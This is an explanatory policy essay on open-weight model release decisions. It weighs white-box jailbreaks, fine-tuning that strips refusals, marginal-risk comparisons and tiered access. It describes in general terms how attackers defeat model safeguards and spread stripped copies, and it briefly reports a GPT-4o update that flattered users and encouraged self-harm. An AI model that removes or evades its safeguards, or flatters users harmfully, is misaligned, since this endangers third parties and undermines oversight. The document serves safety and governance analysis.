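# How white-box jailbreak research should shape decisions about releasing model weights

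## What access to a model's weights allows, and which safeguards it removes

A large language model is a program that uses billions of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, the program processes a vast number of examples while an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights to improve its output. The weights determine the model's behaviour, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, explained in a 2024 report. Anyone with a copy of the weights can therefore run the model and change it.

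Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model's answers, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of open-weight models. Most such models are not fully open source, because their developers withhold the training data and code.

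Publishing a model's weights lets a hospital run the model without sending patient records to anyone, and lets a small research group adapt it to a language that the developer neglected. People who want help with a cyberattack or a weapon can download the same weights. Researchers have found many ways to attack a model using white-box access, which is the ability to read its weights and internal activity as well as its answers. A white-box jailbreak uses this access to defeat a model's refusals without retraining it. How much such attacks should count in a decision to release a model depends first on what an attacker can do with the weights that a customer of a hosted model cannot.

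### Safeguards inside the model and around it

OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Its weights fill about 65 gigabytes and can run on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes. Nearly all the expense is in producing the weights, which anyone can then download for free.

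A model trained only to continue text will continue a harmful request much as it would any other, so developers add refusal training. In this later stage, they train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for declining, until it usually declines. OpenAI trained gpt-oss this way to refuse requests for illicit advice, among other things, and to resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around refusals. Refusal training is a model-level safeguard because its effects are stored in the weights, along with everything else the model has learned. Filtering the training data is another model-level safeguard, which OpenAI used to keep out hazardous biological knowledge. Filtering aims to prevent a model from learning such material, whereas refusal training only affects whether the model shares what it has learned.

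System-level safeguards operate outside the model. A provider can filter each request before the model receives it and each answer before the customer does. It can also keep logs, look for patterns of misuse, close accounts and decide who may use the model in the first place. In August 2026, the journalists Baptista and Chen described Anthropic's Mythos as a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations. Other people cannot use Mythos because Anthropic controls access to it.

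Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer enforce filters and monitoring. These work only if every request passes through them, and a person who runs the model on a private machine can leave them out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as valuable to release alongside a model but trivial for its users to disable. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that monitoring, automatic classifiers and bans all require control over access, and that the remaining refusal training is often easy to reverse for someone with the weights. The institute's testers met occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and got past them by repeating the request a few times.

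### Levels of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven ways of sharing a model, from keeping it completely secret to publishing its weights, data and code. What an attacker can do depends mostly on whether they have access to an API, hosted fine-tuning or the weights themselves.

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this black-box access, meaning that the customer can observe the outputs but cannot inspect the weights or the computations in between.

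With hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model further on them, and the customer then sends requests to the customised version. The weights never leave the provider. *Antibody* (2026), a paper on defences for such services, assumes that the provider controls the whole training process and the customer controls only the data. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) also allows the customer some control over the training settings, but the provider still has several defences, such as inspecting requests and answers with an unmodified copy of the model or mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training.

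These services still carry a risk because providers do not repeat their expensive safety training after each customer's fine-tuning job. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing defences, warns that even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and that a small proportion of harmful examples can weaken them further. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. In May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never used the service, and after January 6, 2027 existing customers will not be able to start new jobs. Their customised models will work only until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

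A person with the weights has white-box access to the model, with no provider in between. Public release gives everyone white-box access, but a developer can instead limit it to outside evaluators it selects. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats white-box access as the deepest of three levels for outside evaluators.

| Access | What an attacker can see | What an attacker can change | What an attacker can repeat | What the provider can still do |
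|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | Answers | The requests | Requests, until the provider imposes a limit or a ban | Log, filter, ban, patch, withdraw |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Answers from the original and the customised model | The requests, the training data and sometimes a few settings | Requests and training jobs, all in the provider's view | All of the above, and also screen the data, alter the training or refuse the job |
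| Weights | Answers, weights and all internal activity | Anything in the model or around it | Anything, without limit or record | Publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to remove copies |

### What each attack requires

An API-only attack requires an account and an internet connection. The attacker varies the wording or number of requests and learns only from the answers. The skill required ranges from persistence to the ability to automate a search. The provider supplies the computing power and may also be monitoring the requests. Anthropic invites security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review, and a provider that learns of a weakness this way can fix it for every customer at once.

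White-box jailbreaks require the weights and enough computing power to run the model. Some use information from inside the model to search for inputs that get past its refusals. Others interfere with the model directly, without any training. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a 2024 finding that a small part of a model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses. Devising such a method takes expertise, but applying one takes much less because ready-made tools exist.

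An attacker who has the weights can also remove safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model further until it stops refusing. This requires training examples, more memory than running the model does, and some familiarity with standard software. NTIA judged that customising a model generally takes far less knowledge, money and computing than training one from scratch. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can at best make removing them more laborious.

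Once one person has removed an open-weight model's refusals, by whatever method, and shared the stripped copy, others can use it without any skill in attacking models. According to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 that were labelled as having had their safeguards removed. The difficulty of an attack on an open-weight model therefore mainly affects how soon the first stripped copy appears, and has little effect on how many people can use it afterwards.

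### Attack success rate and uplift

Researchers usually score an attack by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies under attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) writes it as

$$ASR = \frac{N_{\text{violating}}}{N_{\text{evaluated}}}$$

where the numerator counts the responses under attack that break the rules and the denominator counts all the responses under attack that the testers judged. The benchmark pairs this figure with the rate of unsafe responses to the same requests without an attack. A success rate of 30% tells us little about an attack if the model would have complied with 28% of the requests anyway.

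An attack's success rate also depends on how many times the attacker can try. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that when *p* is 1%, the same attack has about a 60% chance of succeeding within 90 tries and about a 98% chance within 400. A provider can notice 400 attempts at the same forbidden request and close the account, but it can't see attempts made on an attacker's own machine. Retraining on that machine is also unmonitored, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) observes that an attacker who holds the weights can train for longer.

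Errors in grading add up in the same way. A grader that mistakes one refusal in a hundred for compliance has a 98% chance of recording at least one false success in 400 tries. The test questions can also mislead. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that models often "fail" many test questions without any attack, and asks whether these models are very unsafe or the tests fail to measure safety. One of its examples is a request to explain the paid subscription model of adult websites, which a model has little reason to refuse.

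A government most needs to know a model's uplift, which is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from using it. Attack success rate doesn't measure uplift, because a model may comply and still give a useless answer. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures how accurate a model's answers are after a jailbreak, using harmless questions. Its experiments include a Llama model instructed to refuse school mathematics problems, which have answers that are easy to check. Suppose that such a model solves 90 out of 100 problems when free to answer. Under attack it answers 80 of them, but the attack has disturbed its reasoning and only 20 of the answers are right. The attack success rate is 80%, but only 25% of the answers are correct. The paper therefore reports both the share of requests that get past the refusal and the share of those that are answered correctly. The "tax" is the accuracy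 that the model loses under attack.

A correct answer from a model may give no uplift, because the person might have found it elsewhere or might be unable to act on it. Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have a model with people who do not. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models answered over 17% of computer-based biology questions correctly, against about 5% for novices with only the internet. The models brought no gain on one test, which asked for long-form answers in virology. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill, which written tests do not measure, so *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) made the comparison through a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Both kinds of study are expensive, which probably helps to explain why attack success rates are much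 more common in the literature.

### Why a release cannot be undone

A provider that hosts its own model can withdraw it or restore an earlier version after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline days after its June 9, 2026 release, following what Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* describes as a US order restricting its use by foreign nationals. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that Anthropic complied within hours, and that on June 26 the government allowed the company to restore the related Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted US organisations.

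None of this is possible with published weights. Casper and colleagues contrast the reversal of GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have recalled and which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A website can delete its copy, which deters casual users but leaves the copies on other people's disks. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral model in 2023 through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to ask for a takedown. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a stripped version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking, but in November Stokel-Walker found another stripped version from the same maker still on the site. Authorities do have some leverage over the largest models, since NTIA expects these to run mostly in commercial data centres.

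Releasing a corrected version does not solve the problem either. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) compares open-weight models with ordinary software, where a flaw usually endangers the people who run the program, so they have good reason to install the fix. A jailbreak endangers third parties. Someone who wants a harmful answer has no reason to install a version that withholds it, and the public is no safer when honest users update. There is also no established channel for sending corrections to models already in use, and a correction may not fit a copy that its owner has modified. Zingg and colleagues conclude that a developer has to test a model before release on the assumption that attackers will tamper with it.

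### The comparisons that matter for a release

Releasing a model's weights makes it possible both to run white-box jailbreaks and to remove safeguards by fine-tuning. If fine-tuning already removes the safeguards cheaply and reliably, a new white-box jailbreak adds little danger, however high its success rate. It should count separately against release only if it costs less than fine-tuning, leaves more of the model's ability intact, or works against a safeguard that withstands fine-tuning.

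A release decision should also compare open weights with API access. Jailbreaks work on hosted models too, and an attacker who can already get dangerous help through an API gains less from downloading the weights. Release adds the misuse that logs, bans, patches and withdrawal would have prevented, plus any help that open weights give in attacking closed models. Whether that is enough to justify keeping the weights private depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible.

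## The view that a release should be compared with what is already available

In 2023, researchers reported that open-weight models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) used this case to show that experts disagreed so sharply about open models because some asked what a model could do while others asked what it added. The paper proposed measuring the marginal risk of deliberate misuse relative to closed models and older technology such as web search.

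Kapoor and colleagues propose a method with six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could build new defences, and states the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. When they applied the method to two threats in early 2024, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people but low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers and defenders had both run such searches for years.

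### From removable refusals to a release decision

Developers have since turned this idea into a test for releasing weights, based on the fact that anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI applied the test to gpt-oss. Other developers had estimated the dangers of their open models by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures only the released version, whereas a determined attacker would retrain it. They retrained gpt-oss until it refused almost nothing, and it kept its general abilities. In July 2026, Thinking Machines, the company behind the Inkling models, likewise wrote in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that a developer cannot treat refusals as a durable safeguard in an open-weight release.

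Jailbreak scores should therefore count neither for nor against a release. Suppose jailbreaks succeed 5% of the time against one model and 60% of the time against another. An attacker who has the weights of both can modify them so that neither model refuses harmful requests.

The important measure is how much help a model can give once its safeguards have been removed. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge of biology. OpenAI and Thinking Machines therefore both tested copies they had trained to comply.

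The developer then compares the stripped model with models that people can already download. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little about an open-weight model once it is public. Thinking Machines asked whether Inkling would add "material incremental risk" beyond that of existing open-weight models.

If the difference is small, the developer may release the weights. Withholding them would deprive hospitals, researchers and small companies of the model, while an attacker would download another one. Both companies found small differences and released their models, but neither based its decision on the comparison alone. Kapoor and colleagues caution that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the added risk.

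### Why the comparison leaves out the safety gap

Marginal risk is the difference in expected harm between a world with the release and a world without it:

$$\text{marginal risk} = E[\text{harm if released}] - E[\text{harm if not released}]$$

Expected harm is an average over everything that might happen, in which likelier outcomes count for more.

In an invented example, a new model scores 10 on a test of dangerous capability with its safeguards on, and 60 after someone strips them. The best stripped model that people can already download scores 58. The safety gap is 60 − 10 = 50 points, but the release adds 60 − 58 = 2 points of dangerous capability.

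Supporters of the marginal-risk view focus on the 2-point difference because attackers could use a model that scores 60 if the developer releases the weights and one that scores 58 if it does not. The score of 10 applies in neither case, because an attacker has no reason to leave the safeguards on. Better refusal training might cut that score from 10 to 5 and widen the safety gap to 55, but attackers would be no worse off. If the best existing stripped model scored only 20, however, the release would add 40 points, which by the same reasoning would be a strong argument against releasing the weights.

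The comparison is fair only if the tester also removes the existing models' refusals. If the tester left the rival's refusals on and the rival scored 12, the new model would seem to add 48 points. Wallace and colleagues knowingly made a milder version of this error, on the side of caution. They fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous tasks but not the open models they compared it with, so they probably overstated what gpt-oss added.

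Even a fair comparison of scores is only a rough guide to harm. A two-point difference may be noise, since Wallace and colleagues report margins of error several points wide on some tests, but it may matter a great deal if it reflects the one step in an attack that no earlier model could complete. Few developers collect enough evidence to tell. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation standards they proposed, and most met none.

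### Which baseline to use

Critics object that a developer can make marginal risk look large or small by choosing what to compare the model with. The table continues the invented example of a stripped model that scores 60.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Points added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, stripped | 58 | 2 |
| Best closed model, as far as attackers can get past its safeguards | 50 | 10 |
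| Best closed model, with no safeguards at all | 80 | 0 |
| The internet but no AI | 15 | 45 |

Real releases raise the same problem. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably better at cyber tasks than any other open-weight model available when it was released, but significantly worse than the strongest closed American models.

A comparison with closed models also requires an assumption about their safeguards. In their biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's o3 model that did not refuse requests. They treated it as an upper limit on what an attacker might get from the hosted model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. This baseline assumes that the provider's safeguards stop no one, so it understates what a release adds if they do stop some attackers. Kapoor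 and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that a hosted model is safe without checking how well its safeguards work.

Developers have not agreed on a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of their safety policies, found them inconsistent about whether to compare a new model with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that some developers compare their models with human performance.

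The formula leaves less room for choosing a baseline than these practices suggest. Without the release, attackers would still have every tool they can already get, so the right baseline is the most useful of those tools. In the example, that is the open model that scores 58. A comparison with no AI instead measures how much danger AI has added in total. That total matters to a government, but a single developer cannot undo it by withholding one model.

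The speed at which open models catch up complicates this reply. The UK's AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. If an equally capable open model is likely to appear soon, withholding the weights prevents only the harm that attackers would have done in the meantime. A developer therefore has to forecast other developers' releases as well as test existing models.

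Nathan Lambert, a researcher who advocates open models, has applied this reasoning to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company announced in April 2026. He argued that if Mythos had accidentally become open-weight, cyberattacks would have increased, but more as an acceleration of existing trends than as a step change. GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and more than a month after its weights were released there was little public evidence of serious harm. A wave of critical software flaws and reported hacks followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his argument but admits to being nervous about it. Acceleration is also harmful in itself, because it gives defenders less time to repair software.

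### Small additions that accumulate

Releases that each pass the marginal-risk test can together create a large danger. Suppose the best existing stripped model scores 58. One developer releases a model that scores 60, then another compares its own model with that one and releases it at 62. After ten releases, each adding 2 points, the best available model scores 78. Every developer has truthfully reported a small addition, yet attackers have gained 20 points. The same test might have stopped a single release that raised the score from 58 to 78.

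*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that developers can exploit this comparison by moving at the same pace in smaller steps. It also notes that small increases add up across developers, so if ten companies each increase the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

One reader replied by imagining three companies racing to build an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has an 80% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of making such an AI safe. The chance of catastrophe is about 89%, but the third company adds less than three percentage points, because one of the other two would probably have caused the catastrophe anyway. The reader was correcting the post's arithmetic, but the example strengthens the post's main complaint, because each company could call its own marginal risk small.

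Courts have heard a similar defence. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without that owner's mine. Some legal systems would still hold every owner liable.

Supporters of the marginal-risk view can accept much of this. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute, or total, risk as well, so that a series of releases does not gradually reach a dangerous level. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends fixing a level of tolerable risk before measuring any additions. In the example, a ceiling of 70 would permit the first six releases and block the seventh, even though the seventh would also add only 2 points. The same report notes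 that stronger defences can keep marginal risk low while models improve. A model that scores 78 may do less harm in two years than it would today if software companies and laboratories have used the time to protect themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by Concordia AI and the maker of the GLM models, recommends that developers regularly review whether accumulated progress has changed the threshold for release.

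A ceiling is hard to keep, however, once another developer has exceeded it. Suppose a rival releases a model that scores 80. A developer whose model scores 75 would then add nothing to attackers' capabilities by releasing it, even though the model is above the ceiling. The marginal-risk test would therefore permit a release that the ceiling forbids. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an association of AI companies, describes the same dilemma, in which fixed standards are clear and consistent but can put a careful developer at a disadvantage, while moving standards allow "risk creep".

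Williams and colleagues found that, by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks took competitors' models into account. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Meta's framework counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that model. Read literally, this condition would exclude both of two equally capable models that anyone could download, because either could replace the other. Williams and colleagues warn that such policies let the least responsible developer set the standard for the whole industry.

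The main weakness of the marginal-risk view is that it gives no developer a reason to stop before the others do. A developer can use the comparison to judge how much difference its own release would make, but only an agreement among developers, or a government, can hold all of them to a limit.

### A model that is easier to use but no more capable

People had been making fake sexual images with Photoshop for years, but Kapoor and colleagues still found a considerable marginal risk from open image models. People could adapt these models to depict a particular person and share the adapted versions, which needed far less skill than Photoshop. Many of the models could run on a phone or laptop. Testing only whether someone could produce such an image would have missed most of the added risk.

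The same can happen with language models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people who want to cause harm can run an existing model and 1% of them succeed, which gives one expected incident. A new model gets the same score on every test but runs on a laptop, so 1,000 such people can use it. If 1% of them succeed, the release raises the expected number of incidents from one to ten, even though the new model is no more capable.

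Attackers also do not always find or choose the most dangerous model available. Williams and colleagues consider a company that lowers its safeguards to match those of an equally capable rival. For misuse not to increase, attackers must already know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues question whether the first two conditions always hold and think the third is unlikely to. Accidental harms, such as bad medical advice, are a separate problem because they tend to increase with the number of people who use a model.

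The formula can accommodate all of this because it measures harm, not test scores. The objection applies to developers who compare only capability, a mistake Thinking Machines tried to avoid. It called a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, ease of customisation or accessibility would make harmful capabilities easier to use. But its reason for concluding that Inkling did not meaningfully broaden access was that people could already download models that were at least as strong. This does not establish that the harmful capabilities of those models were as easy to use as Inkling's.

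Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated marginal risk as depending only on test scores, and that how easy a model is to fine-tune and run could also matter. They focused on the larger gpt-oss model because it was more capable, although many more people have a computer that can run the smaller one.

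## The view that dangerous models should stay closed or gated until their safeguards last

OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that a copy stripped of its safeguards would be little more dangerous than models people could already use. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this standard a "moving target" and object that OpenAI chose and applied it without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability and presented no comparable tests. The three researchers, from the Centre for Futures Generations, a Brussels think tank, had already proposed an alternative in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). They would leave most models open, but above some level of capability a developer could publish weights only with credible evidence that it had brought the risks under control.

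### The argument from irreversibility

Once a model's weights are public, the only safeguards left are those built into the model. Tse and colleagues therefore think the remaining risk depends largely on whether safety training survives further training, and so far it usually has not. Developers can also release a closed model later, but they cannot take back weights they have already released.

The argument for withholding weights applies only to models that could do serious damage with their safeguards removed, for instance by helping a moderately skilled person make a pathogen. Weaker models can do little harm even without safeguards, and Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, accept that the benefits of openness outweigh the risks in such cases. A developer can later release a dangerous model that it wrongly withheld but can never undo a wrongful release,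 so supporters conclude that the burden of proof lies on whoever wants to release the weights.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a model stripped of its safeguards scores two points higher on a biology test than any model people can download, and the margin of error is four points. A developer that looks only at marginal risk could reasonably see no meaningful difference and release the weights, while one that has to show the release is safe would keep them private until someone ran a better test. The second developer also couldn't cite the lack of a disaster so far as proof of safety. Özcan and colleagues warn that the world may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after people have misused it.

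White-box research matters more on this view than on the marginal-risk view. A developer that relies on safeguards to justify releasing a dangerous model is claiming that they will last. One jailbreak or fine-tuning attack that removes them and takes few resources refutes that claim. Toh and Jain would restrict access to a model with removable safeguards until its developer supplied better evidence. Failed attacks prove much less than successful ones, because someone with the weights can try methods that no tester thought of.

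Anthropic has taken a milder position. In July 2026, dozens of companies signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Our position on open-weights models*. He opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but he wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developers intend. He argued that testing should settle whether open models are riskier, so his proposal doesn't presume that weights should stay private.

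### The value of waiting

Let *B* be the benefit that people forgo while a developer waits, *L* the loss that a release would make permanent, and *p* the probability that waiting prevents that loss. The developer should wait when

$$p \times L > B$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can release a model now or first spend a year on its safeguards. The delay would cost users $2 billion in benefits. An immediate release has a 5% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and the year's work would remove that danger. Waiting prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × $100 billion = $5 billion, which is more than the $2 billion it costs, so the developer should wait. It should release immediately only if the chance of disaster is below 2%.

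Waiting can be the best choice even when an immediate release would do more good than harm. If the model would bring $10 billion of benefits over its lifetime, releasing it now is worth 10 − 5 = $5 billion on average. Releasing it safely a year later is worth 10 − 2 = $8 billion. A developer that considered only releasing now or never would miss the better option.

The answer depends on what the developer does with the year. If the work would prevent only one in three such disasters, *p* falls to about 1.7%, the expected saving falls to $1.7 billion, and the developer should release now. At the end of the year, the developer faces the same question with new values for *p* and *B*. The argument therefore supports a delay only while it is likely to achieve something.

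Its weakness is that nobody knows *p*. If the possible loss were $10 trillion, a probability of just over 0.02% would justify the same delay, and no existing test can distinguish 0.02% from zero. Putting the burden of proof on the developer settles such cases without an estimate, but only by assuming that a mistaken release is worse than a mistaken delay.

### If a rival releases an equal model

Critics reply that delay achieves little if someone else publishes a similar model. Özcan and colleagues give a supporting example. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of assisting with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 soon outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks, although these did not measure the same risks. More recently, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI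 ban* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models.

Suppose, in the invented example, that a rival is certain to publish an equal model tomorrow. The disaster is then equally likely whether or not the first developer waits, so *p* is zero. Waiting also costs less, because users can turn to the rival's model, but even a remaining cost of $0.2 billion is enough to favour release.

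If the rival has only a 50% chance of publishing, waiting prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 5 = $2.5 billion. Waiting costs (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 0.2) = $1.1 billion, so the developer should still wait. With these numbers, it should release only if the rival is more than about 94% likely to publish. If the rival's model were no use to the developer's own users, the cost of waiting would stay at $2 billion and the cut-off would be 60%.

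Even if a rival is certain to release its model, defenders may have some time to prepare. Suppose the rival will publish in six months. In that time, software companies with restricted access to the first model can find and fix enough flaws to cut the cost of a disaster from $100 billion to $60 billion. With a 5% chance of disaster, waiting six months saves an expected 0.05 × $40 billion = $2 billion and costs half a year's benefits, or $1 billion.

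The value of such a delay depends on the threat. The UK's AISI found that open models' cyber capability lags by several months, which is long enough to repair many software flaws. Biology may be different. Anthropic worries that capable models could help attackers weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years. If so, a few months would do little to prepare defenders for the threat that most worries many supporters of withholding. A longer delay would require every developer of such models to withhold them.

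Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, including in China, and thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. The technology investor David Sacks disagrees. Fortune (2026) quotes his warning that an American AI regulator would create long queues for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage, because China "will not adopt the same constraints". On December 3, 2026, however, DeepSeek published a policy that allows it to withhold the weights of its strongest models (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*). The policy is some evidence against the assumption that Chinese developers will publish whatever they build, though DeepSeek could abandon it.

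### Tiers of release

Özcan and colleagues would replace the choice between open and closed with several levels of access. Anyone could download most models. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, and they would apply for access much as they do for medical data from the UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment with a model in a sandbox without receiving its weights. A model too dangerous for any of these arrangements would stay closed.

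Several other proposals also divide models into tiers, but they draw the lines in different places.

| Proposal | Anyone may download the weights | Restricted or conditional release | Weights stay private | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Low-risk models, which includes most models | Models above a safety threshold with clear scientific value | Models that no form of access makes safe | Government safety institutes, with specialists and security agencies |
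| Toh and Jain | Models of limited ability, meant for learning | Models for research and development, with stricter controls as ability rises | Models at or near the frontier, which vetted organisations can use under supervision | An independent evaluation body |
| Tse and colleagues | Models whose risk is broadly acceptable even after tampering | Models whose risk is tolerable only with further protections | Models that cross a "red line", such as a serious biological threat | The developer, with outside audits for the most capable models |
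| DeepSeek's policy | Models weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model | Models at least that strong but below the frontier | Frontier models, unless the remaining risk is well short of a red line | An internal committee |

To place a model in a tier, evaluators need to know what it can do after tampering. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends giving auditors full access to the model for this purpose. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers present the results in a safety case, a structured argument linking a precise safety claim to its evidence. For example, a developer might claim that even a copy with its safeguards removed gives novices no meaningful help with a particular weapon.

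Toh and Jain rate each model on its capability, autonomy, the possible consequences in its field of use, and its purpose and safety record, and the strictest rating decides its tier. A model of moderate ability that can act for long periods without supervision would therefore face the same restrictions as a frontier model. Tse and colleagues would set the danger threshold lower for open weights than for a hosted model, because the provider of a hosted model can still block some misuse.

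*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy requires the company to test middle-tier models without guardrails, give priority to protections that still work after release, and consider releasing the models in stages. For frontier models, the policy puts the burden of proof on those who want to publish the weights. But DeepSeek defines its tiers by comparison with other models, so whenever a rival publishes a stronger open model, more of DeepSeek's models fall into the least restricted tier. Özcan and colleagues made the same complaint about OpenAI's test.

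Outside judges would not always agree. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies of Sciences and one from the RAND Corporation. Both found that making such a weapon still required considerable expertise. The National Academies focused on specialised design tools and mentioned general-purpose models only as a possible future concern. RAND examined the general-purpose models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert level. A safety institute that relied on RAND's report would probably set stricter tiers than one that relied on the National Academies' report.

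Restricted downloads also depend on every recipient keeping the weights secure, since one leak can make them public. A licence offers little protection after that. Chinese researchers reportedly used Meta's Llama for military purposes although its licence forbade this. Toh and Jain acknowledge that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless. They claim only that tiers would make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive.

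### Concentrated power and commercial interest

If safeguards never become durable, the most capable models may never qualify for release. Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world might then have no access to these models. Toh and Jain concede that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that giving vetted researchers access only partly solves this problem.

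Amodei's answer, reproduced in the newsletter The Code, is that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation. He adds that testing frontier models more strictly than weaker ones helps the companies that are catching up, including those with open weights. This is a fair answer to complaints about the cost of testing, but it doesn't address gating. A challenger would face the same restrictions once its model reached the frontier, and the strongest models would remain under their owners' control. If a company or government used that control to gain a permanent lead, waiting would also have caused irreversible harm, and anyone who gives special weight to such harm has to count it.

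Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favour restrictions, because it sells access to closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) says the company was the only frontier laboratory that refused to sign the open letter, and that it is defending its business model. Google and OpenAI signed, although they depend on the same business model. Amodei replies that he opposes a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models, a measure that would shield his company from competition without stopping attackers.

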